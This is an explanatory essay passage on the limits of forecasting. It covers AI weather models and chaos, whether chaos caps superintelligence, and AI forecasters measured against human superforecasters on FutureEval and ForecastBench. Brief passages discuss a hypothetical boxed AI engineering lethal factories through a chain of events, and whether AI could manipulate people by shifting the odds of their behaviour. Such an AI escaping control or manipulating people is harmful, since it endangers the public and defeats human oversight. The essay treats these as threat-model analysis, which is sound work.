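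Vonich and Hakim's follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), makes the second explanation harder to dismiss. They adjusted GraphCast itself instead of the starting state, and its forecasts improved about as much as they had from adjusting the starting state. They also tried keeping only the changes to the starting state that helped both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. This narrowed the gap between the two models' improvements from 64% to 10%, which suggests that some of the changes do correct errors in the recorded starting state. However, choosing changes that helped Pangu-Weather was bound to narrow the gap somewhat.

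AI weather models may not reproduce the butterfly effect at all. In a 2023 pilot study, Selz and Craig found that tiny errors grew far too slowly in Pangu-Weather. They have since tested six AI models, starting each one several times from states that differed by a thousandth of the usual measurement error. In a conventional model built on the equations of physics, these differences grew very fast at first. In some of the AI models they did not, as if better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely. In others the differences did grow quickly, but only because of numerical noise, which in some cases disappeared on a different type of processor. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four models that produce a range of possible forecasts. Errors spread to larger scales as expected, but the models reproduced the fast early growth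 poorly. The six-model and four-model studies both started from the same day in June 2021, so they cover little variety in the weather.

Even if a model lacks the butterfly effect, the atmosphere may still have it. But Vonich and Hakim suggest that small errors may have little effect on large patterns in the real atmosphere. If so, the AI models lose little by leaving out the butterfly effect. The tuned forecasts give this suggestion some support, because they followed the real weather and not just another run of the same model.

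*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. The researchers trained AI models on an artificial system, also devised by Lorenz, in which eight slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Models trained only on the slow variables, sampled at widely spaced times, missed the butterfly effect, and their errors grew about eight times more slowly than errors in the true system. Models of the same design trained on the full data reproduced the fast growth, but forecast the slow variables about seven times worse. In this system, at least, errors grew slowly because of what the researchers left out of the training data. Pangu-Weather behaves similarly. The version with daily steps gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version with hourly steps shows something like the butterfly effect and gives useful forecasts for only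 2.0 days. But the hourly version also takes 24 times as many steps, each with its own error, so this comparison isolates the cause less well than the one with the artificial system.

*Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also reports that when nine AI models were run for a year, the stable ones tended to remove noise from their inputs, which makes them poorly suited to testing whether small disturbances matter. The case for a finite limit therefore still rests on physics-based simulations, which put it at roughly two to three weeks for day-to-day weather. Vonich and Hakim have given meteorologists a reason to re-examine that estimate for large patterns, but a superhuman intelligence could not use their method to forecast next month's weather.

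### Does chaos put a ceiling on intelligence?

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos severely limits how good any intelligence can become at some skills. They consider a superintelligence with unlimited thinking power and memory, constrained only by the laws of physics, so a merely superhuman intelligence cannot do anything that this one cannot. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) illustrates the point with three games. Most people learn as children to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so nobody can do better. In chess there was plenty of room to improve on the best humans, whom computers overtook in 1997. In pinball there is little room to improve once the ball is among the disks, because nobody can predict where it will go.

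Chaos rules out some of the feats that people imagine. In one story, an AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation, which starts a long chain of events that ends with factories that can kill everyone. AI Impacts calls this ridiculous, because no intelligence could foresee the whole chain. That seems right, since the AI would have no chance to correct its plan along the way, and its predictions would be less accurate for later steps.

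Many forecasts don't depend on the exact path, though. Nobody can say today whether it will rain in Paris on a particular afternoon next July, but climate records show how often it rains there in July. A superhuman intelligence asked about that afternoon would give a probability close to the base rate. Such forecasts would be well calibrated but would barely distinguish wet afternoons from dry ones. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable, and that a superintelligence might find patterns in them that people have missed. But they note that in some systems the statistics themselves drift unpredictably, and in others a tiny difference at the start determines which of several long-run patterns the system settles into.

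An agent can also avoid relying on what it can't predict. An engineer needs to know the pressure of a gas but not the path of each molecule. AI Impacts notes that professional pinball players keep the ball away from the chaotic parts of the board by catching it on a flipper and sending it up ramps that return it to them. Steering events this way still takes some prediction, but only over short distances and where errors stay small.

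A smarter agent could still have a large advantage over people despite chaos. People face the same limits and have still crossed oceans and built cities. To show that the advantage would be small, someone would have to show that people have already found most of the predictable patterns in the world, which chaos theory doesn't address. In a contest, an agent also only has to predict better than its rivals. If one shipping company can forecast storms eight days ahead and another ten, the second can move its ships first, even though neither can forecast three weeks ahead.

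The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence matters less over long periods. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives, whose work involves longer time horizons. They conclude that people assisted by narrow AI systems could compete with a superintelligent one. AI Impacts replies that the data would look the same if chief executives needed other qualities, such as charisma, as well as intelligence. It accepts that extra intelligence brings smaller returns in chaotic settings, but not that the returns fall to zero. It also doubts Barak and Edelman's conclusion because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

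AI Impacts makes weaker claims about the brain than about pinball. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, usually with errors that grow substantially in less than a second, so even an excellent copy of a brain might soon diverge from the original. AI Impacts infers that people may be harder to manipulate than many writers fear. But it concedes that researchers can rarely tell chaos from noise in recordings of a whole brain, and that some behaviour is plainly predictable. A shopkeeper who halves his prices can expect more customers without predicting what their neurons will do. Manipulating people likewise only requires changing the odds of what they do, so chaos in the brain offers limited protection.

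### Processes with no shortcut

Chaos limits prediction because nobody can measure the starting state exactly. Even with an exact measurement, the only way to learn the result of some processes may be to carry out or simulate every step. Computer scientists call this computational irreducibility. Eclipses are easier to predict, because an astronomer can calculate the date of a distant one without working through every day in between.

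Any error in forecasting a computationally irreducible process comes from reasoning, as it does when judging whether a 300-digit number is prime. It is therefore unrelated to irreducible error in the Brier score, despite the similar name. A real agent with limited computing power may be unable to remove the error in time. Faster computers help, because an agent can forecast an irreducible process if it computes the steps before they happen.

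By Rice's theorem, no single procedure can decide for every computer program whether what it computes has a given property, unless the property holds for all programs or for none. No procedure can always find the shortest description of a string of data either. Therefore, no agent, however intelligent, can have a method that always reveals whether a shortcut exists. Mathematicians have also proved that, for practically any time limit, a computer can solve some problems within the limit but not in much less time.

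*The Structure of Opacity* acknowledges that the theorems about shortcuts cover all possible programs and do not single out any natural process. Every process that people care about could have a shortcut, and the theorems would still be true. Proving that a particular problem has no shortcut is extremely hard, and mathematicians have not managed it even for the problems they most strongly suspect have none. The claim that a living body or an economy is computationally irreducible is therefore a conjecture, based mainly on failed searches for shortcuts.

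Chess is a useful test because the rules are exact and there is nothing to measure. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a network to judge positions by imitating Stockfish, a leading chess program that searches through possible moves. The network reached a rating of nearly 2900 in online blitz games without searching, but it remained weaker than Stockfish. *The Structure of Opacity* treats this gap as a sign that nothing compact can replace the search. The result also supports a more optimistic reading, since the network plays at grandmaster level and must have found shortcuts for much of what Stockfish works out by searching.

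## How much room is left above the best human forecasters

Chess programs overtook the best human players in 1997 and have pulled further ahead since. Researchers disagree about whether AI could surpass human forecasters in the same way. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools.

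Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology" that machines win at chess because people calculate slowly, and that few real-world tasks depend so heavily on speed. They think trained forecasters have already removed nearly all the error that can be removed, and that most of what remains comes from chance in the events themselves.

The blogger Scott Alexander disagrees. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), he puts the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters rather than level off at or slightly above them. In an earlier post, he admitted that he had thought about Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction for a long time without finding a decisive refutation. He expects a clear answer within about two years.

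Both views are consistent with an AI matching the best human forecasters, but they differ on what comes after that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* claimed in July 2026 that AI had probably matched them on one benchmark, though Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that no entrant had reliably beaten the market prices it was given.

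Narayanan and Kapoor use "irreducible error" to mean error due to chance in the events, whereas in the Brier formula it depends on what information the forecaster has and can be large even where nothing happens by chance. Nobody can observe either quantity directly, so researchers can only notice that better methods have stopped helping much and try to work out why.

### Prediction markets and simple formulas

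*Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared prediction markets with much cruder methods on more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and 97 films. For football, the crudest method gave the home team a 58% chance every time. A slightly better formula adjusted this figure for each team's wins in its last 16 games. The Las Vegas betting market could also reflect anything else gamblers knew.

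The crudest method's predictions of the final difference in points had a typical error of 14.5 points, compared with 13.7 for the formula and 13.3 for the market. The market was only 3% more accurate than the formula. In baseball, the market and the formula were equally accurate to two decimal places, and both were barely better than giving each team a 50% chance of winning every game.

For films, the formula predicted opening-weekend takings using only the number of screens showing the film and the number of web searches for it in the week before it opened. Its predictions were typically wrong by a factor of about 2.0, compared with 1.9 for the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a play-money market. Predicting the average takings for every film would have been wrong by a factor of about 6.7. So two or three facts gave nearly all the accuracy anyone achieved, and Goel and colleagues suggest there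 may be "rather severe limits to prediction".

A 3% improvement can be more substantial than it sounds. Many researchers measure accuracy by *R*², the share of squared error that a method removes compared with predicting the average every time, so a perfect method scores 1. In the football example, *R*² is about 0.11 for the formula and 0.16 for the market, which means the market removed about 50% more squared error than the formula did. Alexander makes a similar point using the errors themselves, noting that knowing which teams were playing and how good they were reduced the error by 0.8 points, and the market reduced it by another 0.4.

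He also argues that sport is a poor guide to other subjects because leagues try to make it unpredictable. They cap salaries and share out new players so that teams are evenly matched. He illustrates why with "heightball", an invented sport that nobody would watch because the tallest player always wins.

Goel and colleagues had anticipated this objection and repeated the football test using only games between a winning team and a losing one. The market's lead over the formula was still only 0.3 to 0.5 points. But many of these games were not very one-sided. For example, the test would include a game between a team with nine wins in 16 games and a team with seven, and if the weaker team were at home, the formula would give it a 52% chance of winning. So this test provides little evidence about events that are nearly certain or nearly impossible.

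Film studios don't try to make their takings unpredictable, so the films are a better test. On the same scale, the formula's *R*² was about 0.87 and the market's 0.88. However, cinemas give more screens to films they expect to be popular, so one of the simple formula's two inputs, the number of screens, was itself partly a forecast by people in the business. The market added little to the formula, but both were still typically wrong by a factor of about two. That error might be due to chance or to something neither took into account.

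Prediction markets have grown enormously since 2010. Alexander had an AI system repeat the sports comparison with recent bets on Polymarket and Kalshi, another prediction market, and it reported almost the same result. He couldn't follow its reasoning, though, and doesn't vouch for the result.

### Predicting how children's lives turn out

The Fragile Families Challenge tested whether far more data would help. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how 160 teams tried to predict outcomes at age 15 for children born in large American cities around 2000. The teams had 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, from interviews, psychological tests and home visits between the child's birth and the age of nine. They also had the age-15 outcomes for half of the families, and had to predict them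 for the other half.

The best predictions had an *R*² of about 0.2 for the child's school grades and for the family's material hardship. The best *R*² was only about 0.05 for the other four outcomes: the child's perseverance, whether the family had been evicted, whether the child's main carer had lost a job, and whether that carer had taken part in job training. An *R*² of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only about a tenth.

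A simple model with four variables did nearly as well as the best of the 160 entries. The variables were the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and the outcome, or a close proxy for it, when the child was nine. The teams used very different methods, but even the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the actual outcomes.

The *R*² values are hard to compare because, as *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out, the outcomes were not equally common: 23% for job training, 21% for losing a job and 6% for eviction. Giving every family a 6% chance of eviction would produce a Brier score of about 0.056, and an *R*² of 0.05 improves this only to about 0.054. Neither set of forecasts does much to distinguish one family from another, even though both scores look excellent.

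Four years later, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues investigated why the predictions of school grades had been so poor (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). They interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children had much higher or lower grades than the best algorithm had predicted. They separated irreducible error from the error that better predictions from the same data would remove, as the Brier formula does.

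Some of the irreducible error came from events after the children turned nine. The father of a girl called Bella died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. A boy called Charles was taking lessons online and had moved to the basement, where he often played video games. His grades averaged 1.75 that term on a scale from 1 to 4, although the algorithm had predicted 3.15. His mother then banned him from the basement, and his grades recovered.

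In other cases, the interviewers had missed something or measured it too crudely. While her mother was in trouble, a girl called Lola got to school every day because an elderly neighbour got her ready each morning, but the study had no record of the neighbour. Another girl, Hennessey, had answered that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option available. They fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. Hennessey's grades averaged 1.25 instead of the predicted 2.71.

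A better reasoner with the same data could not have known about Lola's neighbour, or that Bella's father was going to die. But it might have made better predictions, because the algorithms had only 2,121 children to learn from. Even if the 12,942 variables were reduced to 1,000, an algorithm that considered each variable and each pair would have 500,500 quantities to estimate. It could easily miss a real pattern or find a false one. Collecting more facts about each family would reduce the irreducible error but could make these mistakes more likely.

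A forecaster that already understood how children's lives develop would not need to learn everything from those 2,121 cases. Lundberg and colleagues see no evidence that such knowledge exists today and say it is unclear whether it ever will. Their interviews can't show how much of the error such knowledge would remove. Some children lose a parent and continue to do well at school, even though a death in the family is an easy explanation for bad grades in hindsight. An *R*² of 0.2 was therefore the best anyone managed with those data in 2017, and the best possible figure may be higher.

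### Does geopolitics leave more room than sport?

Alexander compares the sports results with results from Metaculus, mostly on geopolitical questions. In sport, prediction markets had a Brier score about 0.04 better than someone who says 50% every time. On Metaculus, professional forecasters beat the same baseline by 0.13. That is about three times the improvement in sport, so the sports results can't show the limit for all subjects.

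This shows that the limit found in sport doesn't carry over to geopolitics, but not how much room is left above the professionals, because 50% is a very weak baseline for geopolitical questions. If only 30% of the questions resolved "yes", saying 30% every time would already account for 0.04 of the 0.13. Easy questions, such as Alexander's example of whether the United States will bomb Canada next month, account for some of the rest. Anyone who says 1% on that question gains almost 0.25 over the baseline, and a superhuman intelligence couldn't gain noticeably more.

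Alexander was answering Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the 2010 study and had argued for a low ceiling in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026). Reeves calls the advantage of prediction markets "razor thin" and suggests that most predictions are about as hard as predicting next month's weather. The comparison may hold for a close election a year away, but it doesn't hold for politics in general. Forecasters can measure almost nothing today that helps them predict whether it will rain on a particular day next month, but they can predict that the current president will still be in office then and nearly always be right.

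Questions that nearly everyone can answer, or that nobody can predict well, leave little room for improvement. A better forecaster could outperform good human forecasters only on questions where the available evidence bears on the answer in ways those humans miss. We can't tell how common such questions are from the average football and Metaculus scores.

Human forecasts on many long-range questions probably contain mistakes that a better reasoner could correct. Alexander suggests that, barring accidents such as an asteroid strike, whether AI will have taken most human jobs by 2050 may depend on a few facts about AI and economics that a genius could work out today. This seems too optimistic, because the answer also depends on future laws and discoveries, and the philosopher Karl Popper argued that people cannot predict their own future knowledge.

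### Three estimates of the highest possible score

To estimate the best score anyone could achieve, Alexander uses a scale derived from Metaculus results. Saying 50% to everything scores about −20, GPT-4 scores 0, the professionals score about 35, and a perfect forecaster would score 100. He puts Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally good human forecasters, between 40 and 50. He then makes three guesses, which he calls anchors, about how far the best possible AI could go:

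- **56**, if it improves on the best people by as much as prediction markets improved on simple formulas.
- **65**, if it beats Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety, by its own account, beats ordinary superforecasters.
- **85**, if forecasting resembles chess. The best programs can now beat top players after giving up the equivalent of 2.4 pawns, so those players must be at least that far from perfect. Alexander rounds this to three pawns, which is about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He then allows three times the gap between Samotsvety and the professionals.

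To explain what these scores mean, he imagines a prediction market at 50% for an event that will happen. He estimates that, on average, an AI scoring 56 would forecast 54%, one scoring 65 would forecast 56%, and one scoring 85 would forecast 62%.

An average of 54% sounds hardly better than a guess, but it conceals much larger disagreements with the market. Suppose a well-calibrated AI looks at many markets standing at 50%, and says 64% for half of them and 36% for the rest. Of the events that happen, it will have given a 64% chance to 64% and a 36% chance to the other 36%. Its average forecast for events that happen is therefore

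0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36% ≈ 54%.

An AI could thus average 54% while disagreeing with every market by 14 percentage points. The same calculation for all three anchors gives these results:

| Best possible score | Average forecast for events that happen | Forecasts that would produce this average | Expected Brier score (market: 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 54% | 64% or 36% | 0.23 |
| 65 | 56% | 67% or 33% | 0.22 |
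| 85 | 62% | 74% or 26% | 0.19 |

Even at the lowest anchor, an AI could make a good deal of money by betting against such markets. Whether that would refute Narayanan and Kapoor is less clear, because they don't say how large an advantage must be to be meaningful. They also say they are unsure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. That could matter a lot, since about half of the superforecasters' advantage over other people came from making less noisy judgments. If an AI beat human teams only by being more consistent, the two sides could disagree about who had won.

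The scores are very uncertain. Alexander calls some of his conversions napkin maths and says he relied increasingly on AI to do them. The scale is also logarithmic, so a gain of ten points does not always mean the same improvement in accuracy. He thinks this matters mostly below zero, but he is not confident.

The figure for Samotsvety matters more. Its published record suggests a score of 50, but Alexander describes the page as something of an advertisement, and one of his reviewers thought 40 was more realistic in messier conditions. The anchor of 65 appears to be 50 plus Samotsvety's 15-point lead over the professionals. If Samotsvety's score is 40, its lead is only 5 points, and the same reasoning gives 45. The chess anchor also uses three times this lead, so it would fall by at least 30 points. An AI at 45 would still beat every human forecaster on the list, but not by the margin computers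 have in chess.

Some of Alexander's readers objected to the chess comparison because a program can practise chess by playing itself millions of times, which isn't possible with world events. He answers, fairly, that this affects how hard it would be to build such an AI, not how far people are from the limit. But every mistake in chess is a reasoning error, while a forecaster also makes errors because of what she cannot know. Chess mistakes worth three pawns can't show how large a share of her errors those are. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people are far from perfect at chess but deny that they are as far from perfect at forecasting, and the comparison assumes that this denial is wrong.

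The second anchor has better support, despite the doubts about the numbers. Alexander says people in 2010 would probably have guessed that a score of 35 was close to the maximum. If Samotsvety really does better than that, the best forecasters of 2010 were not at the limit, and there is no particular reason to think today's are.

### Why there is no single ceiling

Alexander concludes that the maximum must be a particular number, which people can now debate, though he acknowledges that he gets a single number only by treating geopolitical forecasting as uniform. The best *R*² was about 0.88 for films, 0.2 for school grades, 0.16 for football and 0.05 for evictions. Higher values may be possible, but the true limits are very unlikely to all be the same. A tournament's limit is an average over its questions, so the organisers can raise or lower it by choosing different ones.

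The limit also changes as an event approaches. Goel and colleagues mention a market on whether Colin Powell would win the 1996 Republican nomination for president. The price collapsed minutes after he scheduled a press conference, because traders guessed that he was about to withdraw. No public information had justified such a low price an hour earlier. Bella's grades would likewise have been easier to predict after her father's death than when she was nine.

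The limit on how well someone can predict an event can depend on what information they have. Powell presumably knew what he was going to announce. A few generals may know much of what looks like chance to people forecasting a war from newspapers, so a superhuman intelligence with access to private messages could do far better than one restricted to public sources. A contest in which both sides had the same documents would test Narayanan and Kapoor's claim more fairly, but it would understate the ability of an agent that was good at finding things out.

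A tournament also wouldn't reward forecasters for noticing what nobody has asked about. Alexander's example is spotting the risk of a pandemic like the coronavirus before anyone had thought to write a question on it. An AI could be much better than people at choosing which questions to ask, even if it were only slightly better at answering theirs.

If human forecasters stop improving, that may be because they have reached the limit of what can be predicted, or because they share the same habits and read the same news. Either could also explain the agreement among the 160 teams. Roulette players also did about equally badly before Thorp and Shannon built their device, and they would have been wrong to conclude that nobody could predict the wheel.

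An AI that clearly pulled ahead of the best human teams on geopolitical questions would refute Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If AI levelled off at the human level, that would be some evidence for their view, but the AI might have stopped improving because it learned from human writing or had too few resolved questions to practise on. The evidence would be stronger if several systems, trained in different ways and given different information, all levelled off at about the same score.

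## Whether more capable AI systems forecast better

By late 2026, AI forecasters had roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. Nobody has yet shown that they are clearly ahead, so the results are not yet evidence about superhuman forecasting. They are more useful for comparing AI systems with each other. The more capable systems usually forecast better, but researchers have found some questions on which extra capability doesn't help and others on which it seems to make forecasts worse.

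### Keeping the answer out of the test

Developers can test an AI forecaster quickly on past events because the outcomes are already known. The Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* explains that they can give it a snapshot of old data, check its forecasts, change its instructions and run it again on the same questions. A person who has learned the outcomes can't be retested this way because they can't forget them.

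But the AI may have the answer too, even when developers try to prevent it. They may be wrong about where its training data end, and a search tool limited to pages from before the event can still return one that somebody updated afterwards. If a forecaster with a Brier score of 0.20 learns the answer to even one question in ten, the score improves to about 0.18. In the Good Judgment Project, training improved the scores of people working alone by the same amount.

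Tests on questions that nobody can answer yet avoid the problem, but researchers have to wait for the results. Metaculus runs a series of such tests called FutureEval. *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) describes the round that began in January 2026. Metaculus released a question every two hours, day and night, and closed it 90 minutes later. The round's 173 AI forecasters, which Metaculus calls bots, answered questions such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

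Metaculus chose ten professional forecasters for their records on its site, and they answered 99 of the 297 scored questions. They had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts, which the bots could not see. Metaculus then compared the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots, which it picked by their results on the other questions so that luck on the 99 couldn't affect the choice.

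The bot team's score on a yes-or-no question is

100 × ln(*b*/*h*),

where *b* and *h* are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what actually happened. Zero means that they did equally well. If the professionals gave 60% to the true answer and the bots gave 49%, the bots score about −20. If the bots gave 59%, they score about −1.7.

### AI teams against professionals

The table gives the bot team's average score per question in each round with a professional team. The range for summer 2026 is a rough calculation from the published p-value.

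| Round | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 |

The bots showed no sign of catching up with the professionals in the first four rounds, then closed most of the gap in less than a year. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) still projected that AI would overtake its professionals around mid-2027.

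*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the latest round. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. But the data are also compatible with a five-point lead for either side, so the teams may still differ in skill. We also can't conclude that the bots are still gaining, because the change from spring to summer was well within what chance would produce (p = 0.784).

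The professionals look stronger when compared with the bots individually rather than as a team. Four of the ten beat every individual bot in the summer round, and nine did in the spring. One likely reason the two teams were still nearly level in the spring is that the professionals had read each other's forecasts, so each of them already had some of the benefit of teamwork. The bots worked separately, so combining their forecasts cancelled more of their random errors. But adding more bots doesn't keep helping. A team of all 274 bots in the summer round scored −12.08.

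AI systems also did well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to anyone. They came first, second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants in the one that ended on 5 September 2026. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of a cruise ship. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

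The Hindustan Times notes that entrants to the Cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and that its questions cover only about four months. The scoring also rewards forecasters who stay closest to the truth for longest, which should favor an AI system that can check the news all day. A single contest also gives only one ranking, which depends partly on luck.

Luck is an even bigger problem with betting profits. A developer at Preseen, a forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. We hear about this because it was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, while nobody reports how many people lost similar stakes.

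### The dispute over ForecastBench

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on dataset questions and market questions. A program generates the dataset questions from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The market questions come from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and are more often about single events.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41 against the assumption of equal accuracy. Two entries from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14. These values are too high to establish a difference, but they don't prove that the systems and superforecasters are equally accurate. The Institute claimed only that parity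 was likely and said that the results fitted parity better than an AI lead.

Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no AI had done before. The Institute considers this more significant than success on dataset questions, where AI has an advantage in looking up figures and working out base rates. But entrants could see the market prices for the market questions, and it is unclear how much Cassi's system added to those prices.

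The human score is the weakest part of the comparison. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and the AI systems have since answered different questions. The Institute has to estimate how the superforecasters would have done on the newer questions, and it acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time. Dominus found that the superforecasters' published score had fallen by 4.7 points in four months, even though they had made no new forecasts, because the Institute's reference point had moved.

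Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity on these grounds. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but some of its objections are sound. The superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Teamwork made forecasters in the Good Judgment Project more accurate, so the 2024 results may well understate what people can do. Good Judgment also says that some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really dataset questions. Its clients tend to ask about new situations with little data, and it hasn't found language models equal to superforecasters on those, though it admits that the sample is small.

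Its other evidence is less convincing. It cites a *Financial Times* test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI did no better than the market. Before the cut of September 2025, superforecasters gave it a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI fell below 90% for a time. The superforecasters were right, but a forecast of 92% was hardly wrong, and a single cut can't show that certainty was justified. Good Judgment also said that Metaculus's professionals had always won "by a large margin". That was a fair description of results up to mid-2025, but the two rounds published since then were close.

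Early results on ForecastBench have misled people before. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary table that covers only dataset questions. By April, three of the four had fallen below the superforecasters, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on that table. The Institute thinks these early results are fairly stable, but more of them may still fall.

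Collecting new human forecasts would help more than arguing further about the old ones. The Institute planned to collect a new set in autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published any results by early December. Good Judgment would prefer a continuous contest, in which both sides keep updating their forecasts, because another one-time round would immediately start to go out of date.

### What improves as the models do

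Part of the progress comes from better reasoning. In the spring FutureEval round, Metaculus ran eight models in two versions each, one of which reasoned more before it answered. The version that reasoned more scored higher in all eight pairs. If the extra reasoning made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 256, though the pairs answered the same questions and so weren't fully independent. GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 with more reasoning and 4.6 with less, on a scale where zero is the average of Metaculus's own bots. Both versions had the same instructions and the same news service, so the difference probably came more from fewer reasoning errors than from better information.

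Newer models don't always beat older ones, though. GPT-5.1 finished ahead of GPT-5.2 in the same test, and the much older o3 came fourth. The differences among the leaders were too small to rank them with confidence.

The research procedure around the model has become more important. Metaculus gives all its own bots the same simple instructions, whichever model they use. The best of them came second out of 96 bots in the second quarter of 2025, but only 18th out of 173 in spring 2026. They have also done less well in the Cup than the specialised systems. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, one of them came 33rd out of the 54 entrants who answered most of the questions in the spring 2026 Cup. In the summer 2025 Cup, a similar bot with an older model came 37th out of 51.

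Much of this procedure is what a careful person would do with unlimited patience. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes programs that guide a model through a long research process and tell it when to hand part of the work to other copies of itself. Even the simple Metaculus bots have instructions to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how each outcome could come about. Their instructions include a reminder that the world usually changes slowly, which pushes their forecasts towards the base rate. Each bot then forecasts five times and combines the answers, which reduces noise.

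People can follow the same advice, but they get tired and inconsistent. Superforecasters owe much of their advantage to consistency, so an AI might match them largely by following the advice every time, without understanding politics any better than they do.

Better reasoning has made language models' diligence more useful. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says that a year earlier he thought language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting. He now thinks they reason through questions much as a skilled person does. He works with Preseen, so he is not a neutral observer, but the Metaculus results also shifted in the models' favor over that year.

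### Growth that suddenly stops

More capable models can also forecast worse. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested 29 language models on quantities that grow faster and faster and may then stop growing or collapse. In one experiment, they gave each model 60 numbers from the rising part of a simulated epidemic, without saying what the numbers were, and had it forecast the number of new infections up to 210 steps later. In the simulation, a public-health intervention made cases peak and fall.

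The models answered with five values, the highest of which was the 90th percentile, which the result should have only a 10% chance of exceeding. Merrill and colleagues compared each model's accuracy with its general capability, measured by an index that combines many AI benchmarks. In the table, a positive correlation means that more capable models tended to forecast better, and a negative one means that they tended to forecast worse.

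| Quantity | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simulated epidemic | −0.62 |
| Simulated steady growth followed by a fall | +0.61 |
| Measles cases in US states, two weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| Measles cases in US states, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| House prices in US cities, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Prices during hyperinflation, one to four years ahead | −0.59 |
| Recent influenza seasons in the US | +0.14 |

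The more capable models detected the accelerating growth more readily and extended it further. Their low estimates hardly changed, but their 90th percentiles rose with the trend and were far too high when growth stopped. In the simulation with steady growth, extending the trend too far caused much smaller errors, and the more capable models forecast better, as usual. The recent influenza data showed no clear relationship between capability and accuracy, perhaps because even the fastest-growing flu epidemics rise much less steeply than the worst measles outbreaks.

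Most forecasting benchmarks would miss this failure, because they ask whether a quantity will pass a single threshold. Suppose two forecasters both give a 25% chance of more than 1,000 cases. One puts her 90th percentile at 2,000 cases and the other puts his at 200,000. If there are 500 cases, both have a Brier score of 0.0625 on the threshold question. But the usual score for a 90th percentile charges a tenth of the distance by which it was too high, so she pays

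0.1 × (2,000 − 500) = 150,

and he pays

0.1 × (200,000 − 500) = 19,950.

If the result is above the forecaster's 90th percentile, the penalty is nine tenths of the distance, which discourages forecasters from stating too low a number. Merrill and colleagues used a score that in effect applies the Brier score at every possible threshold and adds up the results. They also tested models on a simulated strategy game, where the more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions but worse on long-range forecasts of quantities. When Merrill and colleagues converted those numerical forecasts into yes-or-no ones, the more capable models again did better.

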